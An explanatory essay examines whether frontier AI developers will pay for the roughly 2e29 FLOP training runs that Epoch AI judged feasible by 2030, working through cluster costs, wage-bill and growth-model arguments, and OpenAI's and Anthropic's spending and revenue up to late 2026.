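# Will AI developers pay for scaling through 2030? The investment question in Epoch AI's report

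## What did the report say about money, and why did it leave the question open?

In artificial intelligence, scaling means training models on more data with more computing power. A training run is the single large computation in which a model learns. Researchers measure its size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it takes, and write 2e29 FLOP for a 2 followed by 29 zeros. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For more than a decade, the largest runs have grown several-fold each year, mostly because developers have used more chips, and their cost has grown too.

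Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, tracks this growth. Its public database covers more than 3,700 models, the earliest from 1950. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) gives the group's mission as improving society's understanding of where AI is heading. Donors pay for most of the work. The latest grant in Epoch AI's *Funders* list is $22.7 million in general support from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, in October 2026.

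Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, August 2024) concluded that training runs of 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. That figure assumes the existing trend continues. The largest runs at the time used about 5e25 FLOP and were growing about fourfold a year, which over six years multiplies them by roughly 4,000. Epoch AI compared the increase from GPT-4 to a 2e29 run with the increase between two OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-4. GPT-2 took about 2e21 FLOP in 2019 and GPT-4 took about 2e25 in 2023, so both increases are about 10,000-fold.

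Epoch uses "feasible" to mean only that there would be enough electricity, chips, data and time. It says in its introduction that whether a company would pay for them is a separate question.

### The four physical limits

Epoch expected electricity to be the first limit on scaling and chips the second. By 2030, a single data center campus might draw 1 to 5 gigawatts, enough for a training run of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. A run spread across sites in several regions might draw 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP. Epoch counts chips in H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One developer might devote 100 million H100-equivalents to training, with a range of 20 million to 400 million, which would allow 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP.

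Data had the widest range, 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP, because nobody knows how far images and video can substitute for text. The highest limit was latency, the minimum time that data takes to pass through a model. A training run processes its data in batches, one after another, so a very large model would eventually need more batches than it could process in a reasonable time. Epoch AI put this limit between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP.

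Later evidence bears on some of these numbers. Erdil (2024), another Epoch paper, found obstacles to scaling beyond 2e28 FLOP and a latency wall at 2e31, though much larger batches might overcome them. The chip projection has held up so far. Epoch assumed that chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year and that chips would get 44% faster each year, so the computing power added annually would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. On electricity, Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough power but has trouble getting it to data centers. Epoch raised the same concern in 2024, when a new transmission line took about ten years and the average wait for a grid connection had reached five.

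### What a run of that size would cost

The price of all this sits in a footnote. It starts from 30 million H100-equivalents running for three months. An H100 can perform about 2e15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, the coarser arithmetic that Epoch expected developers to adopt by 2030. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for one another, so Epoch assumed that they would achieve 40% of their peak speed. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, and the sum comes out as it should:

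30 million chips × 2e15 FLOP per second × 40% × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 1.9e29 FLOP

The footnote gives no starting price for the chips, but elsewhere Epoch AI put an H100 at about $30,000, so 30 million would cost $900 billion. Nobody would buy H100s in 2030, however. If chips improve 44% a year, then after six years one new chip matches the performance of nearly nine H100s, and about 3.4 million new chips replace the 30 million. If the price of a leading chip also rises 10% a year, each one costs about $53,000. The total is then roughly $180 billion, close to Epoch's own figure of around $200 billion.

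The length of the training run affects the cost as much as the price of the chips does. A six-month run needs half as many chips as a three-month run, which lowers the hardware cost to about $100 billion. Developers cannot extend runs indefinitely, because a rival who starts later gets better chips and methods. Epoch AI has estimated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and at that length the hardware would cost about $70 billion. Shorter runs are just as possible. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a follow-up from September 2025, cites reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months, and a two-month run of the same size would need $300 billion of chips.

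The footnote's estimate also seems to cover only the chips. A training cluster, the whole installation on which a run takes place, also includes servers and networking. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) broke down the hardware and energy costs of past runs and found that chips made up 44%, the rest of the server 29% and the connections between servers 17%. If those proportions hold in 2030, the cluster would cost about twice as much as its chips. Epoch separately expected the power supply to add about 40% to the cost of the chips. These estimates are consistent with Epoch's main text, which says only that the cluster would cost "on the order of hundreds of billions of dollars", but $200 billion is probably closer to the bottom of that range than to the middle.

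### The price of a cluster and the cost of a run

After a training run, a cluster's owner can train another model on it or use it to serve customers, so the hardware cost of one run is only the value the cluster loses during it. Accountants call this the amortized cost. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware cost $800 million to buy, while the amortized cost of the run, including energy, was $40 million.

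The method used by Cottier and colleagues can also be applied to 2030. They assumed that AI hardware loses about 28% of its value in the first year, because newer chips do the same work for less. In their formula, a training run uses up the hardware's value at a rate of about 32% a year, so three months on a $200 billion cluster would cost about $16 billion. The historical trend gives a similar figure. They found that amortized costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected a $1 billion run by the start of 2027. Three more years of growth at that rate would bring the cost to about $14 billion.

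A developer can use the amortized cost to judge whether a model will pay for itself. The purchase price determines who can attempt the run and how much they lose if demand never comes. Many developers rent their chips from hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centers: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and, by most counts, Oracle. The owner's spending on a new cluster is capital expenditure, or capex, which covers long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. The owner can pay for it out of operating cash flow, the cash its business generates before such purchases. Whatever is left is free cash flow. If capex exceeds operating cash flow, the owner has to draw on savings or raise outside money.

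### Would anyone pay?

Epoch gave this question one short section, titled "Will labs attempt to scale to these new heights?" Epoch noted that larger models had consistently been better and that spending on training runs had been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024) relayed a story from The Information that Microsoft and OpenAI were working on a data center project that could cost as much as $100 billion. The project included a supercomputer called Stargate, due to launch in 2028. To Epoch, this suggested that large technology companies were preparing for the scales in its analysis.

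The report then named two developments that could convince developers and their backers to spend more. First, a newer model such as GPT-5 might bring in more than $20 billion in revenue within a year of its release. (This is money earned over the year, whereas annualized revenue, which companies quote more often, scales up a recent month or quarter to twelve months.) Second, models might fit smoothly into existing work, operate a web browser or a whole virtual computer, and work independently in the background. The potential return was much larger, a share of the roughly $60 trillion that the world pays for labor each year.

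Epoch left the question open. It called the investment "at least plausible", gave that as its reason for studying the physical limits, and said a thorough analysis of investment decisions was outside the scope of the report. The amount also differs between sections. In the introduction, Epoch refers to a willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI expansion, and in the later section to "upwards of tens of billions" in large training runs. The two are compatible if the first describes what developers must build and the second describes what a run uses up, but Epoch did not draw that distinction there.

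An interview from the same year helps to explain why the report left the question open. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director and the report's first author, appeared on episode 37 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024). He said that better hardware explained only a small part of the growth in training runs, because AI chips had been improving by about 35% a year while the computing power used in training grew fourfold a year. The most important factor was developers' willingness to spend more. Asked why their spending rose so steadily, Sevilla could only offer guesses. Perhaps developers scale in stages because each run teaches them how to manage a larger one, and a failed giant run would waste a lot of money. Or perhaps they hold back because the same run will be cheaper later.

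Epoch could extrapolate the other constraints from utilities' demand forecasts and chipmakers' announcements of new plants. For developers' willingness to pay, it had a trend line but no good account of what produced it.

### From power and chips to investment

In its 2024 conclusion, Epoch stressed uncertainty about power and chip manufacturing rather than investment. The emphasis changed in *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned and which carries a notice that the views are the authors' own. Epoch AI judged that the technical challenges of data, hardware and electricity all appeared surmountable until 2030, and wrote of the growth in computing power: "The largest uncertainty is whether investments will continue growing".

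The follow-up still expects clusters to cost about $200 billion. The main change was in Epoch's confidence about the physical constraints. The follow-up's summary, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, says that electricity is unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028 and that the problem seems solvable after that. It also says that scaling could certainly become too expensive and developers might stop investing, but that there was little sign of this. Epoch therefore still expected developers to keep investing. A frontier developer with an obvious interest in that forecast had paid for the study, which is a reason to check the forecast against what companies have since spent and earned.

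The follow-up adds that investment interacts with all the other bottlenecks, as the 2024 analysis already shows. The 2024 supply estimates are based on the plans of utilities and chipmakers, which depend on how much demand those companies expect. The model also uses a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data center power and growth in chip production, on the reasoning that whoever invests heavily in chips will invest in electricity too.

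TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, is the clearest case. From 2014 to 2023, its capital spending grew by about 15% a year and its production capacity by about 8%. Epoch AI estimated that if capital spending grew 50% a year instead, capacity might grow 27%. TSMC would have to be willing to spend that much, and Sevilla told Filan that the company might be afraid of over-committing to AI without knowing whether the demand was a passing fad. A chip shortage in 2030 could therefore look like a physical limit but actually result from doubts about money several years earlier.

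A developer willing to pay for new power stations could also get far more electricity than the utilities' forecasts imply, but Epoch thought the developer would have to plan three to five years ahead. It would have to commit the money before anyone knew what the resulting model would earn. Epoch later used the term "lead time" for the delay between deciding to build computing capacity and having a deployed model that shows what the money earned. Lead time grows with the size of the project, which Epoch thinks pushes investors to build in smaller steps. A developer that wasn't convinced until 2029 would probably be too late for a 2030 training run, however much it was then willing to pay.

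## Does the prospect of automating labor justify the cost?

Epoch AI's 2024 report argued that if developers could build AI that effectively substitutes for workers, it would make economic sense to invest trillions of dollars to capture even a fraction of the world's $60 trillion wage bill. The argument doesn't count any extra growth that automation might bring. A year later, in *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI was more guarded and called investment of hundreds of billions "potentially justified if AI can automate significant tasks".

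Neither report works out how large the fraction would have to be. Suppose an investor buys the $200 billion of chips in Epoch's footnote and wants the money back over four years with a 10% annual return. The sum works like a mortgage with equal yearly payments:

$200 billion × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻⁴) ≈ $63 billion a year

That is about 0.1% of what the world pays for labor. On the same terms, $3 trillion of investment would need about $946 billion a year, or 1.6%.

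These payments have to come out of what the owner has left after paying for electricity, staff and sales. The AI also has to cost customers less than the wages it replaces, or they have no reason to switch. And the AI might not work. The table adds these conditions one at a time, with percentages of the $60 trillion in brackets.

| Condition | $200 billion invested | $3 trillion invested |
|---|---|---|
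| Yearly payment to the investor | $63 billion (0.1%) | $946 billion (1.6%) |
| Sales needed if operating costs take half of revenue | $126 billion (0.2%) | $1.9 trillion (3.2%) |
| Wages replaced if customers pay half the wage for AI | $252 billion (0.4%) | $3.8 trillion (6.3%) |
| The same, if the project has a 10% chance of success and otherwise earns nothing | $2.5 trillion (4.2%) | $38 trillion (63%) |

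The halves and the 10% are only illustrations, and the buildings and power plants that would make up part of a $3 trillion investment should last longer than four years. Still, the wage-bill argument looks strong for one cluster of the size Epoch priced. It is much weaker for the trillions of dollars Epoch applied it to, unless investors are fairly confident that the technology will work.

### What would earlier automation be worth?

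In Appendix F of its 2024 report, Epoch AI also asked how much a society would give up to have automation sooner. It modeled one representative person who consumes the same amount, c, every year until year T, when AI automates labor and consumption becomes infinite.

The person's satisfaction in any year is −c^(−γ), a negative number that approaches zero as consumption rises. The years after automation therefore add nothing to the total, and only the years of waiting count:

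V(c, T) = −c^(−γ) × (1 − β^(T+1)) / (1 − β)

Here β is the weight a person gives to next year relative to this one. Epoch used a discount rate of 2%, so β is 0.98. The other parameter, γ, controls how quickly additional consumption loses its value. Now give the person a choice between consuming c₁ with automation in year T₁ and consuming c₂ with automation in year T₂. If the two are equally good, then

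c₁/c₂ = [(1 − β^(T₁+1)) / (1 − β^(T₂+1))]^(1/γ)

Epoch set γ to 1 and moved automation from year 30 to year 20. The numerator is 1 − 0.98²¹, or about 0.346, and the denominator is 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 0.465. The ratio is 0.74, so the person would give up 26% of consumption every year until automation arrives. Americans consume about $18.75 trillion a year, which makes the sacrifice worth about $4.8 trillion a year. (The report prints $4.7 trillion, perhaps because of rounding.)

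The report also mislabels γ as the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people move consumption from one year to another when interest rates change. With this utility function, the elasticity is 1/(1 + γ), so setting γ to 1 implies an elasticity of 0.5. An elasticity of 1 would mean logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would be infinitely valuable and the formula would break down.

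Epoch called its assumptions aggressive. The strangest one, infinite consumption, affects the result less than the discount rate does. If automation raised consumption tenfold instead, the ten-year advance would still be worth 24% of yearly consumption, and if it only doubled consumption, 15%. Raising the discount rate to 10% a year, the return the investor wanted in the earlier example, lowers the value from 26% to about 7%.

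The size and certainty of the advance matter even more. Bringing automation forward by one year, from year 30 to year 29, is worth about 2.3% of consumption, or $440 billion a year. A 10% chance of the full ten-year advance is worth about 2.6%, or $480 billion a year. Americans would pay these sums for at least two decades, so the appendix can support very large spending even on milder assumptions than its own. But it doesn't estimate how much sooner automation would arrive if someone spent $200 billion, or $3 trillion. Without that estimate, nobody can use the formula to decide whether a particular cluster is worth building.

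### Why might growth speed up tenfold?

The report's largest claim is that economic growth could accelerate tenfold or more if AI replaced most or all human labor. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments for and against this. It defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%, roughly ten times the usual rate. Thirty years of growth at 30% would multiply output about 2,600 times.

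The main idea is that AI would remove a limit on investment. A society can use its savings to build more machines, but not to add more workers. If AI can do people's work, savings can also increase the supply of labor, and every input to production can grow together.

In one kind of model, this is enough to make growth accelerate continually. Output is Y = A × K^β, where A is the level of technology and K is capital, which now includes AI workers. (This β is not the discount factor above.) Investment in research raises A, but new ideas become harder to find. Growth accelerates if β plus the long-run response of technology to research is greater than 1. Erdil and Besiroglu used an estimate of 0.32 for that response in the United States, meaning that 1% more research input eventually improves technology by 0.32%. Growth therefore accelerates if β is above 0.68. If doubling capital doubles output,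 β is 1, well above that threshold.

The paper's next model assumes no technological progress, so growth comes only from building more digital workers. Growth exceeds 30% a year if each worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves. The cost estimate assumes that AI software could match the efficiency of the human brain, which performs perhaps 1e15 operations a second. That much computing power cost about $15,000 at the time, so an economy would need to save about 20% of its output, as Western countries have done in the past. However, the brain figure is a best guess, and if a digital worker cost ten times as much, the economy would need to save nearly all of its output. The paper adds that a burst of automation over a few years could also cause a surge in output, even if the surge were temporary.

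They considered objections based on regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, and people's preference for goods and services from other people. They also discussed Baumol effects, in which some essential tasks are hard to automate and hold back the whole economy, however cheap everything else becomes. They found none of the objections decisive and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

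For someone buying chips in 2029, the timing of an economic explosion matters as much as its likelihood, because one in 2080 would not repay a cluster that is obsolete by 2034. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of an earlier acceleration in AI research, where better models help to produce the next generation. It calculates that the process would sustain itself if each one-point gain on Epoch's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Its rough estimate of the actual productivity gain per point since the launch of coding agents is 9%, and the figure has been rising. The paper warns that even if the gain passes the threshold, models might become much better at AI research without improving as much at the other valuable work that investors in labor automation are counting on.

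### GATE's $25 trillion recommendation

Epoch has also built a simulation that combines these ideas, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three connected modules. In the first, spending on chips, data centers and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The second converts effective compute into automation by increasing both the share of the economy's tasks that AI can perform and the number of digital workers performing them. The third combines digital workers with people, machines and natural resources to produce output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

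A "social planner", an imaginary figure who controls the whole economy, decides how much to invest and tries to maximize a representative household's consumption over time. Under the default settings in Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch described that result as unrealistic. Three months later, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. In another newsletter, Epoch AI wrote that GATE "(dubiously) predicts" this figure.

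Potlogea and Ho tried to find out why real investors spend so much less. They first assumed that developers capture only part of the value of their research, which barely changed the initial investment. They then added a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together, these changes reduced investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far more than anyone spends. They suggested other explanations, including future regulation, heavy taxes on unusually high profits and the unknown cost of robots, but could not identify the main one. They also acknowledged that investors might see something important that the model gets wrong.

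They still treated the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. This is weak evidence, because GATE assumes the answer to the hardest part of the question. In the model, any task can be automated with enough computing power and innovation, and software without a body can replace people at every task. An investor who doubts either assumption has no reason to accept the $25 trillion figure.

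### Who would keep the gains?

Appendix F and GATE both count benefits to society, whereas a private developer can count only what customers will pay it. Suppose an AI system does a job that pays $50,000 a year and costs $5,000 a year to run. A developer with no rivals could charge almost $50,000. If two developers have equally good systems, each will undercut the other until the price is close to $5,000. Customers then keep most of the savings, and neither developer earns enough to cover the cost of its training run. A government could still justify the spending, because its citizens benefit whether customers or developers keep the savings.

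The usual reply is that developers need only a small share of such a large sum, and the table above supports this for a $200 billion cluster. The GATE test supports it less than it first appears to, because the test reduces the return on research but doesn't show what happens when developers compete on price. *GATE* leaves different market structures to later work.

Companies' spending gives some idea of what they expect to keep. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about twice that. Wachter and Wachter argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. They calculated that the investment projected through 2027 would be consistent with a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7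 times as productive. That is a large bet, but far smaller than a bet on replacing most human labor. The calculation shows only what would make the spending reasonable, and the firms could be wrong.

### When partial automation is cheaper

Customers may not want to replace workers completely, even when they can. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that good accuracy is often cheap, while near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more. A company should therefore stop improving its AI when the next gain in accuracy costs more than the labor it saves, and leave the remaining work to people.

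They tested this on computer vision, using 420 tasks in 263 occupations and a survey of 3,778 workers and experts about the accuracy each task requires. When each firm paid for its own system, automation made economic sense for only about 11% of the pay for these tasks. Most of the savings came from partial automation.

This is a problem for the growth models, which depend on AI taking over most tasks. It also weakens the case for ever-larger training runs if customers are content with a cheaper model. But frontier developers sell the same model to many firms. Li and colleagues found that sharing the development cost across the economy sharply increases the amount of work worth automating, and that firms that adopt such systems typically automate most of the task. Partial automation can also pay very well, because 11% of a large wage bill is a lot of money. But the 11% applies only to vision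 tasks, so it can't simply be multiplied by $60 trillion.

### Small gains so far

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects much less from AI than Epoch does. Potlogea and Ho summarize his forecast as AI raising American GDP by less than 2% over ten years. They reply that standard growth models produce large accelerations in growth even with strong Baumol effects, and they find such confident skepticism hard to justify.

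The measurements available by late 2026 look more like Acemoglu's forecast. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small because the United States imports most of the equipment. These figures measure the effect of the spending and don't show whether the investment will pay off. Productivity bears more directly on that question. Furman saw signs of a small productivity gain but called them "debatable and not large".

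Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appeared small and that the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) contrasted financial markets' strong response to AI with the limited signs of change in output and employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* covers the year to the third quarter of 2026, but the figure does not separate AI's contribution from other causes of productivity growth.

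Results for particular industries and uses are more encouraging. *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank nonetheless found gains of about 30% in two specific uses. The Bureau of Economic Analysis paper *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* associates AI with higher productivity in its main model, though the result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed executives, found that adoption was widespread but shallow. Measured gains were smaller than executives perceived, and they seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than from cutting costs. If that continues, total wages may be a poor basis for estimating AI's revenue.

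None of this rules out larger gains from better models. Carollo and colleagues themselves think large and lasting productivity effects are likely. The statistics are also too coarse to show whether a single cluster would pay for itself. On the assumptions in the table, a successful $200 billion cluster would save its customers about $126 billion a year after paying for the AI. That is less than 0.4% of American GDP, which is compatible with Acemoglu's forecast and easy to miss in national data. A $3 trillion investment would have to save customers about $1.9 trillion a year, or 5.6% of American GDP. Even if half the savings went to customers abroad, the American half would exceed the gain Acemoglu expects after ten years.

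## What have developers spent and earned since?

AI's effect on national productivity was still hard to see in late 2026, but companies had not waited for it before building.

### From Stargate to $3 trillion in commitments

In early 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a $100 billion data center project. The plan had grown by January 2025, when OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investment firm MGX announced the Stargate Project, which was to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years. Stargate became a group of sites and contracts instead of one supercomputer. Its first campus, in Abilene, Texas, came online in 2025, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and OpenAI had by then signed deals under which it could spend more than $1 trillion on computing power.

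Such totals are plans, but OpenAI's actual capacity has also grown quickly, though from a low base. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the power capacity of the data centers OpenAI rents at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that the 2025 capacity is equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, up from about 100,000 in 2023. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026.

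OpenAI rents most of its computing power, so much of the construction appears in the hyperscalers' accounts. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' capital expenditure at about $410 billion in 2025. Epoch AI found that hyperscaler capex grew by about 70% that year, which implies roughly $240 billion in 2024. Wachter and Wachter's figure for five companies was lower, at $380 billion, so the two counts must define spending differently.

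As of October 2026, the same four companies planned to spend up to $740 billion that year. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, planned to spend up to $88 billion more. In April, several banks, including Evercore and Bank of America, forecast that AI-related capex would reach $1 trillion in 2027. That would be a much smaller percentage increase than in 2025 or 2026, although the companies have raised their 2026 plans since those forecasts.

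Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also made large spending commitments for later years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, relays a Bloomberg count of them. Leases that have not yet started make up $1.3 trillion, and some of them run for 30 years. Orders for equipment, energy and buildings make up $1.9 trillion. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion.

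The $3 trillion total includes more than training clusters. It also covers Meta's consumer hardware and content deals at Alphabet and Amazon, and the companies report their commitments in different ways. Adding the total to annual capex would count some spending twice, because an order for chips becomes capex when the chips arrive. The total also overlaps with Anthropic's commitments, which *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts at $895.4 billion. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon and Google, so the same data center can be counted in both Anthropic's commitment to rent it and Amazon's or Google's commitment to build it.

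### Did GPT-5 bring in $20 billion?

Epoch's first sign was a newer model, such as GPT-5, earning more than $20 billion within a year of its release. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. The company is private, but enough of its financial results have leaked to piece together the following year.

| Quarter | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $3.8 billion | $1.4 billion |
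| October to December 2025 | $3.8–5.7 billion | $1.4–2.3 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $5.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |

Some of these figures are calculations. *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (凤凰网, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 2.6 times its revenue a year earlier, which gives the figure for the third quarter of 2025. The figures for early 2026 are calculated from growth in the following quarter, which was 18% for OpenAI and 144% for Anthropic according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The ranges for late 2025 assume that revenue rose steadily, and the upper limit of Anthropic's range comes from its annualized revenue of $9 billion at the start of 2026.

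OpenAI as a whole took in roughly $23 billion in the year after GPT-5's release, slightly above the $20 billion mark. This figure includes revenue from the first and last quarters in proportion to the days that fell within that year.

But not all of OpenAI's revenue came from GPT-5. The company was already earning about $3.8 billion a quarter when the model came out, and would have taken in $15 billion over the next year without growing. It also sells image generation and advertising. Customers had moved on to successors such as GPT-5.5 well before the year ended, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of a $20 monthly subscription to attribute to each model. Developers now replace their models so often that Epoch's test is hard to apply to any of them.

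Investors probably care more about whether a developer can keep selling each new generation, and by that measure the sign has appeared. Anthropic took in $28.6 billion in six months of 2026. But the sign came too late to explain much of the spending. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate seven months before GPT-5's release, and the hyperscalers were already increasing their capex by 70% in the year the model came out.

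### How far can agents work alone?

The second sign was AI that could use a computer and work on its own in the background. Products like this now exist and sell well. Epoch AI found that demand for frontier language models had "grown explosively" in 2026, particularly for coding and other work by agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that even an early tester who disliked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 praised its computer-use feature as "nuts".

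Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But Baslandze and colleagues found that AI use across the wider economy was widespread but shallow. The second sign has clearly appeared in software and only partly elsewhere. AI is some way short of being the substitute for human workers that Epoch described in its $60 trillion argument.

### Revenue against the threefold trend

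In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI noted that frontier developers' revenue had been growing about threefold a year. It calculated that revenue would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if that growth continued. Anthropic has grown far faster, with its quarterly revenue rising twelvefold in the year to September 2026. OpenAI's rose 2.6-fold, slightly below the trend. The two companies' combined quarterly revenue rose fivefold, from about $5.2 billion to $27 billion.

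The combined figure is imprecise because the companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes all the sales that cloud companies make of its models, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. In September 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was widely reported as $70 billion. A month later, the company put it at about $50 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). According to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, 2026), the higher figure had counted partner sales in full. By that method, OpenAI's revenue might be about the same as Anthropic's, which was $68 billion a year at its latest quarter's rate.

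OpenAI's growth then stalled. Forlini reports that its annualized revenue was still roughly $50 billion at the end of November, partly because of the poor reception of GPT-6.2. At threefold growth a year, or about 9.6% a month, revenue would have risen from $50 billion to $60 billion in those two months. OpenAI had apparently expected something similar, since the actual figure was about 20% below its internal target. Two months is a short period, though, and OpenAI's growth has been uneven before, at 18% in the second quarter and almost 50% in the third. If annualized revenue stays at the November level through December, OpenAI will take in about $35 billion in 2026. That would be 2.7 times the $13.07 billion that Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives for 2025.

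Annualized revenue is an imprecise measure. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, explains that OpenAI adds income from current subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. Actual quarterly revenue is more reliable, and OpenAI's $10 billion for the third quarter would come to only $40 billion over a year.

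Anthropic's growth has also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, though 47% a quarter is still more than fourfold a year. Nolan reports that lower prices, from new model versions and contract discounts, cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters. Dina attributes part of OpenAI's rebound to "aggressive price cuts". GATE leaves out this competition, though at Anthropic it has so far offset only about a tenth of the growth.

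The difference in losses is wider than the difference in sales. In 2025, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, although its loss per dollar of sales fell from $1.50 to $1.09. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026), which would bring the third-quarter loss to $13.5 billion. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. Its planned spending on computing power alone would exceed its revenue by about $15 billion.

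Anthropic was close to breaking even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company blamed the loss mainly on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. It also recorded $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. So a developer can sell frontier models without losing as much money as OpenAI does, at least at the present size of training runs.

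### How much of the computing goes into a training run?

The totals above cover everything the companies do with their chips, but the question here is whether anyone would pay for a single 2e29 run. Alphabet and Meta use many of their chips to recommend videos and choose advertisements. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers. Frontier developers also have to run their models for users, which takes 44% of OpenAI's computing power according to one estimate cited by Transformer.

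The remaining spending is on research, and most of that doesn't go to final training runs either. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of all the models it released, including GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data generation, basic research and unreleased models. They also found that final runs made up 12% of research computing spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that had published accounts before listing on the stock exchange.

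These are shares of spending, which is what matters here. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on computing in 2026, uses 44% of it to serve customers and puts a tenth of the rest into final runs, it would spend roughly $2.8 billion on final runs for all of its new models. A single 2030 run would use up about $16 billion of hardware value.

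The share is low because developers want to know that a method works before they commit months of computing to it, and a larger budget for experiments makes the eventual run less risky. If OpenAI ran fewer experiments or served fewer customers, it could increase the size of its largest run several-fold without buying more chips.

### The largest runs and the largest data centers

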